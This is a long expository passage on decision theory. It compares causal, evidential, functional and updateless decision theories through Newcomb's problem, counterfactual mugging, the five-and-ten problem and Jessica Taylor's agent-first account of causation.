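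List thinks arguments that mix the two levels make a category mistake. Birch replies that people mix them all the time, for example when they say they can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. Birch acknowledges that a compatibilist can still reject his proposal. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions that List's view is committed to and presents a probabilistic model in which determinism in physics makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise.

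A decision theorist can put both paths in the hiker's table without settling this dispute, because the hiker doesn't care about the microscopic differences between the two physical states. But those differences matter to Suzie, because they determine whether she wins her bet. Once she includes them in her description of the states, each state is compatible with only one action. The two-level model explains why she seems to have two options, but not what she should hold fixed when she compares them.

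### From reversible laws to causes

Russell argued that the laws of physics don't distinguish causes from effects. Ebtekar and Hutter try to show how causation that runs only from past to future could still arise, using a toy universe with deterministic, reversible laws. Each object has a visible state and an endless row of hidden digits. At each event, an object's digits shift by one place, and the digit that arrives at the centre helps determine its next visible state.

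If the hidden digits start out independent and completely random, the visible states behave like one of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal networks. In one example, a counter takes a random step, copies its position into a memory, and then takes another random step. The memory records where the counter was. If you run the same history backwards, the counter happens to move to exactly the position in the memory, although the two haven't interacted. It then moves back to where it started. Each backward step looks like an unlikely coincidence because the hidden digits are no longer independent of the visible states.

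The direction of causation in this universe comes from its starting point, not its laws. If the hidden digits were independent and random at the end instead of the start, causes would run the other way. Ebtekar and Hutter don't draw definite conclusions about the real universe, which is much more complicated.

An intervention in Pearl's framework, as in Woodward's account, comes from outside the system and changes only what comes later. An agent that treats its own actions as interventions reasons as CDT recommends. But Ebtekar and Hutter point out that a network that represents the whole universe describes only probabilities and not causes, because nothing exists outside the universe to intervene. Interventions make sense for a part of the universe that other parts can influence, and an agent can usually think of its surroundings as such a part. This is harder in Suzie's case, where her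 winnings depend on whether the ancient past determined her own action.

Aram Ebtekar has also used the model to suggest how natural selection might produce CDT agents. Some simple creatures might always do A and others always B, and the more successful kind would multiply. A more sophisticated creature could imagine being each kind and then act like the one that does better. The actions it considers and rejects would correspond to what its rivals do in the same situation.

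Ebtekar accepts that CDT agents might die out where Newcomb-like problems are common, because which agents do better depends on what counts as "the same situation". Creatures that take both boxes do better than those that take one if we compare only creatures that face a full box, but worse if we compare all creatures that face the predictor. The hitchhiker and the termite letter raise the same question of whether to compare agents before or after they learn something.

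### An older picture of choice

Chris Leong, who also writes about decision theory on LessWrong, thinks counterfactuals are confusing because they rely on an older picture of choice, in which several actions are really possible and the best choice is the best of these. That picture doesn't fit a deterministic world, where only one action is possible, so "the best choice" has to mean something else. In CDT, we imagine that the agent magically changes at the moment of decision, which works well in most cases.

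We want two things from a substitute, and they conflict in Newcomb's problem. We want the past to be the same whichever option we imagine, so that the comparison is fair. We also want each imagined history to be consistent, with the forecast matching the choice and each moment following from the one before. Two-boxers give up consistency to keep the past the same, while people who list possible worlds let the past vary to keep each history consistent.

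Leong used to think one-boxers could win the argument by showing that their view doesn't require backwards causation. He now thinks they must also explain why consistency matters more than keeping the past the same. He hopes studying how evolution gave us both intuitions will help, but doesn't yet have an answer.

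## Whether a choice can settle facts it does not cause

One reason to let the forecast vary with the choice is that both may result from the same calculation. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world each work out 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, you can be almost sure that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an accurate predictor and the person it predicts are like these calculators. On their view, imagining a different choice with the same forecast is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336.

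Functional decision theory (FDT), which builds on this idea, keeps the objective world and places the agent inside it. It drops only the assumption that a choice matters solely through what it causes.

### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when they both compute it. They treat causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down the result from a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the result had been different. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

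An FDT agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. It treats its decision as the output of a function that takes its beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action.
2. It lists the outputs the function might return.
3. For each output, it supposes that the function returns it, and adjusts everything that depends on the function, including the behaviour of copies and the content of accurate forecasts. It leaves everything else as it was.
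4. It works out the expected utility of each output and returns the best one.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins run the same function, so no output of that function would make one defect while the other cooperates. The agent therefore compares only two outcomes, $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, and it cooperates.

CDT and FDT can both be written using Pearl's causal networks. The operation do(X = x) sets a variable X to the value x, updates whatever lies downstream of X, and leaves the rest alone. The theories choose the action *a* that maximizes these quantities:

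- CDT: E[U | do(Act = *a*)]
- FDT: E[U | do(F(*x*) = *a*)]

E[U | …] is expected utility, and F(*x*) is the output of the agent's decision function when it has observed *x*. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F(*x*) to both the act and the forecast, so changing F(*x*) changes both. Changing only the act does not change the forecast.

In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from F(*x*) to the cancer, so an FDT agent smokes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT and two-boxing, considers a harder version in which the lesion affects people's decision rules instead of their desires. It argues that FDT should still recommend smoking, because it doesn't matter to you what other people with your decision function do. If so, FDT requires something that affects the outcome to run or model the decision function, and a correlation between a disease and a way of deciding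 isn't enough.

CDT agents also treat the lesion problem and the predictor problem differently if they can act early enough. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would commit to taking one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill that box. It would not commit to not smoking, because this wouldn't reduce its risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal decision theorist can agree, but say that the difference matters only while the agent can still influence the forecast.

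### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Carlsmith's main example in *Can you control the past?* is a twin case in which both twins must make the same choice. You are a deterministic program, and a perfect copy of you is running so far away that no signal could reach it in time. You both receive identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000.

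Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on your copy's. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you would fail however hard you tried. Carlsmith concludes that you control what your copy writes, and should therefore send money to your copy.

Carlsmith distinguishes controlling something from changing it. You don't replace one message on your copy's board with another. But in a deterministic world, you can't change the future in that sense either, because it was only ever going to go one way. Compatibilists think you can still control the future by choosing. Carlsmith argues that they should say the same about your copy's board and some facts about the past. If someone copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday, your choice settles what Monday's program was always going to do with Friday's inputs.

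The example also makes CDT's calculations look strange, because you compare the options using an amount you know you wouldn't get. If you are 99% sure that your copy will take the $1,000, then under CDT sending the money is worth $10,000 to you and keeping it is worth $11,000. But you know that if you send the money, your copy will too, and you will get $1,000,000.

This complaint is even harder to dismiss in *Death in Damascus*, a problem that Gibbard and Harper made popular. Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will meet you there. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and you value survival at $1,000,000. A CDT agent prefers whichever city it expects not to be in. An FDT agent sees that Death will be waiting in whichever city it chooses, so it stays and saves the $1,000.

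Now suppose someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it to pick a city gives you a 50% chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent would refuse to buy it. The agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it calculates that going to the safer city already gives it at least a 50% chance. It refuses even though it is certain that it will die if it chooses without the coin.

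A causal decision theorist can accept everything in the whiteboard story and reply that "control" is just a new name for correlation, because what you write is perfect evidence about your copy's board but has no effect on it. Carlsmith also accepts that your copy controls you as much as you control it, whereas a driver steers a car without being steered by it.

The reply is right that the example doesn't require a new kind of control. An EDT agent would send the money because doing so is good news, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument is favorable to EDT. For "control" to mean more than correlation, it has to exclude some perfect correlations. FDT excludes the one in the termite case, where paying is perfect evidence that you have no termites. An FDT agent refuses to pay because the termites don't depend on its decision function. The question is then whether anyone can say what depends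 on the decision function without relying on correlation or causation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to avoid this question. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and condition on each action they might take. An agent that knows others are similar to it can therefore learn that they tend to cooperate when it does. The paper presents this as a way to get the behaviour FDT aims for without FDT's undefined counterfactuals. But the paper also describes the method as a form of EDT, so its agents would presumably pay when the termite letter arrives.

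### Choosing a policy

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) extends the idea to situations the agent knows it isn't in. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong. In UDT, the agent's decision procedure is a program S, whose input X contains all the agent's memories and sensations. The world is a larger program that runs S. The agent considers how the world would go if S returned one output on X instead of another.

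The choice affects every program that runs S on X or runs something logically equivalent to S. No agent could work out all these effects, so Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies probabilities for them. The agent uses X only to identify which output it is choosing, not to rule out worlds.

Dai's original version chose an output for one input at a time. This can go wrong if two copies of an agent, in rooms numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only by pressing different buttons. Neither copy can tell which button to press without knowing what the other will do. A later version solves this by choosing a whole policy, such as "left in room 1, right in room 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

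EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a policy, E is a way the world might go, and M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts *f*. The agent finds the best policy once, then takes the action that policy assigns to the input it receives.

The standard test case is *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009 with sums of $100 and $10,000. The version here has more lopsided stakes, but the argument is the same. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for your $10. You will never see the predictor again.

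| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −$10 | $1,000,000 | $499,995 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays because it still gives tails a weight of one half when it compares policies, even though it knows the coin landed heads. Paying has the higher average payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.0005% of the time. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents would agree to the deal before the toss but refuse to pay after seeing heads.

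Refusing looks worse in a symmetrical version, where the predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, then pays $1,000,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $999,990 every time, while people who always refuse get nothing. In the original version, someone who pays on heads ends up $10 poorer. The symmetrical case is a good argument for caring about what you would have done, but it doesn't prove that you should lose money for an outcome that didn't happen.

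MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent problem that is closer to ordinary life. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob is very good at predicting how Alice thinks. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 50%, and she loses only 25 cents.

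If Alice does whatever is best given her card, she can't keep a secret. People who want to keep secrets often refuse to answer harmless questions too, so that their silence gives nothing away. But they usually expect more questions, while Alice plays only once.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests explaining this behaviour as cooperation with your past self instead of with a new theory of rational choice. The recommendations stay the same but become less counterintuitive. On this reading, someone who refuses to pay the $10 may be choosing rationally in the usual sense, while letting down an earlier self who would have wanted them to pay it.

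### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). In one of his examples, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this advice is insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone already facing blackmail.

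Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a similar case. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing you $1,000,000, unless you pay $1,000. The blackmailer does this only after predicting that you will pay. People who would pay always lose $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay, refusers lose $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. A refuser who receives the demand loses $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, an FDT agent would pay.

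As with the hitchhiker, which theory does better depends on whether we compare agents before or after the demand arrives. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

His *Procreation* case is more damaging. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You would still rather exist miserably than not exist at all. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father would already exist and could avoid the misery by not having children.

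Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT wins only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They could say that Procreation is unfair because your existence depends on your father's behaviour. But FDT treats your father's decision and yours as outputs of one function, so they can't easily dismiss the case by saying that the decision was his.

Schwarz also doubts that agents need FDT to cooperate or resist blackmail. A CDT agent that cares about its twin as much as about itself will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. This explains how people might have evolved to do both. This approach doesn't help a purely selfish agent or change CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz thinks problems like Newcomb's almost never arise.

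### Supposing something mathematically false

FDT's biggest difficulty is in its third step. If a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To consider defecting, the agent has to suppose that the function returns something it could not return, which philosophers call a *counterpossible* supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula assumes a network that already specifies what depends on the function, and nobody knows how to infer that network from observation.

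Schwarz raises three problems. First, when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. An FDT agent that did the same could conclude that two-boxing would leave the opaque box both full and empty. Second, an agent that supposes a false output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities, because the arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Third, it is unclear how far the change should spread. If the function returned something else in this problem, it might also return something else in others, and the agent could choose an act in this problem for the benefits of a different act in another.

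Schwarz suggests instead supposing something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box." Yudkowsky and Soares had considered imagining that they used a different decision function, but thought it wouldn't help because the predictor forecasts the function they actually use. They would still have to imagine that forecast coming out differently.

That answer seems too quick when the predictor has studied you. If you had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have studied that agent instead, and no mathematical fact would have to change. Schwarz's suggestion works less well for an alien on the other side of the universe who happens to use your decision function, because you could have been different without the alien being different too. FDT seems to need the impossible supposition to make the alien's choice vary with yours.

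Without a good account of these suppositions, an agent can take $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would give it nothing, which is known as the *five-and-ten problem*. Looking for short proofs first helps in a simple world, but Demski and Garrabrant explain that when the world is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be misleading.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its actions doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will associate turning right with being damaged, so it will keep turning left. People have absurd thoughts like this too. Someone who always takes the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." That thought is harmless because they still take the $10, but the robot never finds out what turning right is like because its belief keeps it turning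 left.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that even if there are no correct counterfactuals and agents simply make them up, we would still want to know why some ways of making them up lead agents to take the larger sum and others don't.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

The difficulty is worse if the counterfactual mugging depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks you for $10. If it is odd, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for $10.

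A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but the digit could not have been odd. As *In UDT, no Bayesian updating occurs* puts it, the reward exists only in "mathematically impossible structures". An agent that starts out thinking odd and even are equally likely, and never revises this, will pay anyway. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that consistency seems to require such an agent to keep paying even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. This makes refusing to update much less attractive, because it is odd for an agent to keep paying for a reward that it can see was never possible, rather than one it missed by losing a fair bet.

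The predictor also needs a way to work out what you would have done. Suppose it uses the next digit, 5, instead. To decide whether to reward you, it has to determine whether you would have paid if that digit had been even. Nesov imagines it finding the part of your program that computes the digit, replacing the result with "even", and running the rest.

One commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit were even, because it depends on how the predictor edits your program. There is an objective answer to what you would do if someone *told* you the digit was even, since the predictor can run your program with that message as its input. This makes the version with the message as well defined as the version with a coin, but it doesn't help define the version that depends on changing mathematics. Nesov replied that the digit affects only a small part of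 an agent's thinking, so the edit is easy to locate. He accepted that editing an agent to believe that 1 is even would be much harder.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to give false mathematical statements sensible weights. The method scores each complete theory by the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, so fully consistent theories score 1 and inconsistent ones score less. The method has difficulty when the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different.

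### Whether mathematical facts have to be objective

FDT relies on mathematical facts being the same everywhere. If 6288 + 1048 could be one number in Paris and another in Tokyo, an agent could infer nothing about its twin's choice from its own. But FDT doesn't require functions to exist as independent objects.

FDT also needs physical systems to compute particular functions. Which function a system computes may be less objective than arithmetic, because what a calculator computes depends partly on how we read its display. If someone could interpret a predictor's notes as modelling either your decision function or a different one, FDT's advice would depend on the interpretation.

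In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggests that a general decision theory should allow for the possibility that every mathematical structure exists physically, an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark. An agent could then have preferences about all of mathematics and try to improve whichever parts depend on its choices. Dai adds that if the agent cares about mathematical structures directly, they don't need to exist physically. The agent's probabilities might then measure how much it cares about each structure. Such an agent would not need a physical world, but it would still need facts that are independent of its point of view, because what each program does would still not be up to the agent.

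In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to define which computations the physical world runs. They begin with a problem for agents like AIXI, which stand outside their environments and so need extra rules to translate the state of the world into what their cameras record. These rules make some odd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black, the agent may seriously consider that physics works differently whenever the pixels are black.

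Their agent instead has joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation, the *bridge transform*, then determines which computations the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts would have to be different for the program's output to be different. The agent locates itself by working out where its program is running and on what inputs. It also values computations instead of physical states, so its goals can survive a change in its theory of physics.

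The method doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, which imply that nearly all programs are always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. Unlike UDT, their theory doesn't hold an agent responsible for copies with fake memories. The agent takes responsibility for its response to a history only if the world really ran the earlier steps of that history. They argue that an agent can't learn unless it can trust its memory.

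The theory has an awkward consequence, the *monotonicity principle*, which implies roughly that running an additional computation never makes things worse. Anyone who thinks the world would be better without some experiences will disagree. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

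### Testing agents or advising them

One way to reconcile UDT with CDT and EDT is to treat them as answers to different questions. UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT and EDT identify the best act for someone who already knows certain things. Some defenders of UDT reject this reconciliation because they think a decision problem should specify what happens when we put a given kind of agent into it, not just what the agent believes at the moment of choice.

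In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is evidence of the lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so there would be no such correlation. There would be none in a population of CDT agents either, because everybody would smoke. An agent that believes the stated correlation applies to agents like itself is mistaken, so it seems unfair to blame its decision theory for the result. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes doesn't have this defect, because the predictor can work out what any agent would do on seeing two full boxes and fill them accordingly.

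If we score agents by their average results over the whole problem, an agent that chooses the best policy wins by definition. Schwarz would object to this scoring, since someone looking at two full boxes can't benefit from the average. So the test supports UDT only if we already agree to judge agents as a designer would, before they learn what situation they are in.

Unlike CDT and EDT, UDT also needs a set of starting probabilities that the agent never revises. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of possibilities that had never occurred to them. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski edited in May 2026, describes attempts at a compromise, in which agents revise some probabilities without fully updating on everything they learn. Such an agent could decline to update on a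 coin landing heads but update on a digit of pi being 8. It would then pay in the original counterfactual mugging and refuse in the mathematical one. It would still need a principled way to decide which discoveries to update on.

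## Starting from the agent and deriving physics

FDT has a problem because an agent has to imagine its decision function returning something it could not return. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, who had questioned shminux about listing possible worlds, proposed a way to avoid this. She begins with an agent that can observe, think and act, explains consequences in terms of what the agent can do, and then explains physics in terms of consequences. Most decision theories instead begin with a physical world, work out what would happen in it under each option, and describe an agent as something that picks the best option.

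Taylor calls this view *critical agentialism*. It is "critical" because the agent's beliefs are conjectures that it tries to refute, as in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. She preferred "agential" to "subjective" because a subject might only observe, without acting.

### Statements an agent can refute

If you thought it was a law that you will raise your arm, you could refute it by keeping your arm down. You could also refute "I will do whatever this program outputs" by running the program and then doing something else. Taylor concludes that neither statement can be a law for the agent who is choosing.

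Taylor's argument rules out only the claim that a function you already know and can compute determines your action. One commenter replied that determinists don't claim to know the function that fixes what you do, and that the universe itself might be the only thing able to compute it.

An agent also doesn't need indeterminism to defy predictions. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you tell it that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. You could build this box from deterministic parts, yet no prediction you announce to it comes true. Popper, Donald MacKay and Michael Scriven discussed versions of this puzzle between 1950 and 1965.

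You can test the statement "If I press this switch, I will see the light come on" by pressing the switch. If any one of a finite list of such statements is false, you could show that by taking some action. An agent can therefore have testable beliefs about all its options, even though it will take only one.

Chris Leong objected that testing a theory requires counterfactuals but not agency. A scientist has to be able to say "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false", but needn't add that they could have run it. Taylor thought the two claims were nearly equivalent. Someone who thinks all swans are white and someone who thinks a certain lake has black swans disagree only because some possible observation would distinguish their views, and making that observation involves choosing to look at the lake.

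Leong's objection is a good one, because Taylor's definition of a testable belief already refers to what the agent would observe if it acted. Taylor uses counterfactuals about actions to explain causes and laws, but doesn't explain the counterfactuals themselves.

### From matches to gravity

Taylor next considers causes outside the agent. "Striking this match will light it" is testable for an agent that can strike the match and see the result, but not for one that can't reach it. As in Menzies and Price's agency theory, the meaning of a causal claim depends on what an agent could do, and Taylor ties that meaning to the abilities of the particular agent testing the claim.

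Physical laws come next. Suppose an agent can drop an object from any height it chooses, and a camera prints the object's height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre. If gravity is constant, the printout should follow this formula:

height = starting height − ½*gt*²

An object dropped from 1,000 mm should be at 951 mm after 100 milliseconds. If the printout shows a different figure, the agent has refuted the law, assuming the figures really come from the camera. Taylor calls this kind of assumption a *bridge condition*.

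This agent can test the law only for this apparatus, at heights it can choose and to the camera's precision. It may still believe that gravity works the same way in other galaxies. Taylor uses tests to make the content of beliefs precise where possible, not to forbid beliefs that the agent can't test.

### Running on a computer

The agent can also form hypotheses about itself. Suppose it finds a computer, C, with a camera for input and a motor for output. C keeps a record of everything it has done, so the agent can check whether it follows a particular program. The agent then wonders whether it is running on C. Either of these discoveries would refute the idea:

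- The agent observed one thing at some time, and C recorded a different input.
- The agent took one action at some time, and C produced a different output.

If no policy the agent could adopt would lead to either discovery, the agent *effectively runs on* C. Taylor adds "effectively" because running on a computer may involve more than this. An agent can effectively run on several computers at once, so the definition also covers an agent with exact copies.

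The hypothesis is stronger than it looks. If C follows a deterministic program, it will produce only one output from a given input. But the agent believes that C's output will match its own action, whichever action it takes. So Taylor has to explain how the agent can believe this and also believe that C's program determines C's output.

Her explanation is that the agent can't learn C's output in time to contradict it. By the time it has simulated the first thousand steps of C, C has already taken them. A much faster computer could run a copy of C and report the result in advance, but the report would be one of C's inputs and might change what C does. The fast computer would have to choose its report before knowing how C would respond to it. In the case of the red and green lights, neither report would be accurate.

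Ismael disagrees with the physicist Seth Lloyd, who suggested that we feel free because there is no general way to predict our decisions faster than we make them. Ismael thinks speed isn't the explanation, because even if you could predict your decision early, you could use the prediction to decide differently.

Neither argument proves that agents can't know what they will do. The person with a chip in their brain correctly predicts a lunchtime walk and then takes it. A contradiction arises only if the agent would defy the prediction, so Taylor's explanation works only for defiant agents.

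Another worry is that an outcome would have two causes, the agent's action and C's output. Taylor considers how they could conflict and finds no moment when they do. Suppose the agent adds a circuit at noon that will override C's output at one o'clock. The decision at noon then determines the output, and the agent's choice at one o'clock makes no difference. If the agent doesn't add the circuit, its choice at one o'clock determines the output.

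### Choosing by implication

Taylor's decision rule, *subjective implication decision theory*, tells the agent to work out what follows from each option, given its beliefs, and take the option that leads to the highest reward. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent reasons as follows:

1. If I take the $10, C takes the $10, because I effectively run on C.
2. If C takes the $10, C's motor picks up the bill, and I receive a reward of 10.
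3. So if I take the $10, I receive a reward of 10.

The same reasoning gives a reward of 5 for taking the $5, so the agent takes the $10.

In Taylor's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin is a second computer, C′, which starts in the same state as C and follows the same program. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects:

| | C′ cooperates | C′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| C cooperates | 10 | 0 |
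| C defects | 11 | 1 |

Both computers receive the same inputs until the rewards arrive, so they must produce the same output. If the agent cooperates, both C and C′ cooperate. The agent is therefore choosing between 10 and 1, and it cooperates.

A CDT agent sees the same table but imagines changing C's output while holding C′'s output fixed, because the two computers are physically separate. Whatever C′ does, the agent gains 1 by defecting. Taylor's agent instead supposes "I cooperate" and accepts everything that follows, including what C′ does.

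In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent believes that the opaque box is full if and only if it will take only that box. Taking only the opaque box implies getting $1,000,000 and taking both boxes implies getting $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to state in Taylor's terms. A predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, provided it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. No one can check that prediction on tails, the only case where it affects the reward. Taylor has the predictor write down its forecast before the toss, which makes it testable if the coin lands heads. An agent that then sees heads believes that paying implies losing $10 and refusing implies losing nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, it would have chosen a policy of paying,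 which is worth $499,995 on average.

Taylor accepts that this is inconsistent and suspects that the cause is *closed individualism*, the view that each person is a single subject with one continuous life. She suggests that a different theory of identity might restore consistency, but had not worked one out. It isn't obvious how this would help, because even if you count as the same subject as the person who would have seen tails, the coin landed heads and nobody will receive the million.

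Taylor confirmed in reply to a comment that her agent also pays in XOR blackmail, the termite letter case, where paying implies that there are no termites.

| | Taylor's theory | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
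| XOR blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

### Evidential decision theory by another route

Taylor first wrote that the theory disagreed with EDT. A commenter pointed out that the two agreed on every problem in the post, and she changed the text to say so.

Taylor's rule and EDT may not agree when the agent is uncertain. The rule needs each option to imply a definite reward, and Taylor acknowledges that it is ambiguous otherwise. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, one-boxing no longer implies that the box is full. An agent that compared only the guaranteed rewards, $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, would take both boxes. It could one-box by weighting the rewards by their probabilities given each choice, but it would then be using EDT's formula.

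Taylor's account of causation has a related difficulty. You can test the claim "If I pay, an inspector will find no termites" by paying, and it would pass every time, just as the claim about the match would. If a causal claim means no more than this, paying causes your house to have no termites. CDT and FDT both avoid this conclusion because each has a way to separate what depends on the choice from what the choice merely indicates.

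Taylor thinks her theory improves on *timeless decision theory*, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, because her agent doesn't have to imagine intervening on a logical fact. An agent that follows timeless decision theory intervenes on the output of its own computation, which is a logical fact, and Taylor objects that logic has no place for interventions. The same objection applies to FDT, whose agents intervene on the output of a function. Taylor's agent, which isn't identical to any computation, supposes that it takes an action it regards as open and infers what the computer must do.

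This avoids starting from an impossible supposition. But suppose C's program necessarily returns "cooperate", and the agent considers defecting. The agent then has to infer that the program returns "defect", which is just as impossible as what an FDT agent imagines. The agent avoids the contradiction only while it hasn't worked out what the program returns.

### Proofs that come too early

An agent may be able to work this out without simulating itself. Taylor later added a note that her theory is vulnerable to the misleading proofs that make an agent take $5 instead of $10, because it uses the "if" of ordinary logic.

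Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how the failure depends on the order in which an agent searches for proofs. For each bill, the agent tries different payoffs and accepts the first one that it can prove would follow from taking that bill. Suppose it tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill, and knows that it does. It can then reason like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof that I take the $5.
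2. Then there is a proof that I don't take the $10.
3. So there is a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0", because its first half is false.
4. I try $0 first, so I accept that payoff for the $10 bill.
5. I compare $5 with $0 and take the $5.

The agent has shown that if it can prove it takes the $5, it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that it takes the $5, so it does. It couldn't reach step 4 without knowing its search order.

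Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, the only kind of search that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are is one that starts with the highest possible payoff for every option. If such an agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would expect the highest payoff from taking the $10, and so would take it. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which can't happen if the agent's axioms are sound.

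Vladimir Nesov's earlier remedy, known as "playing chicken with the universe", works in a similar way. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some option, and if it finds one, it takes that option immediately. Taylor's note recommends this rule, but the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and nobody has shown that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program. The rule is also harder to apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

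Playing chicken puts Taylor's opening argument into practice. She argued that an agent can always refute "I will take action A". A program that plays chicken can do so because it does the opposite of whatever it proves about its own action. A program without this rule may prove that it will take the $5 and then take it. The freedom that Taylor treats as basic therefore looks more like a feature that only some programs have.

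Leong thought misleading proofs were a problem only for systems that use the logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. Taylor replied that EDT has the problem too, since an agent that is certain it will take the $5 can't calculate the value of taking the $10. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realized.

### What the agent could have done

After taking the $10, the agent can run its own program and confirm that it returns "ten". It then has to decide what to make of its earlier belief that it could have taken the $5. Taylor's first answer was counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. She later gave that up and for a while preferred to say that if the agent had taken the $5, it would have had a different program, and so would have found different code when it looked.

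A commenter described how this could go wrong. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite that experience. A world containing such a program might differ from the real one in many other ways, and might offer a reward of 100 for going right. The agent could then keep going right in the hope of being in that world. Taylor agreed that there was a problem, and has since said that the idea works less well than she had thought.

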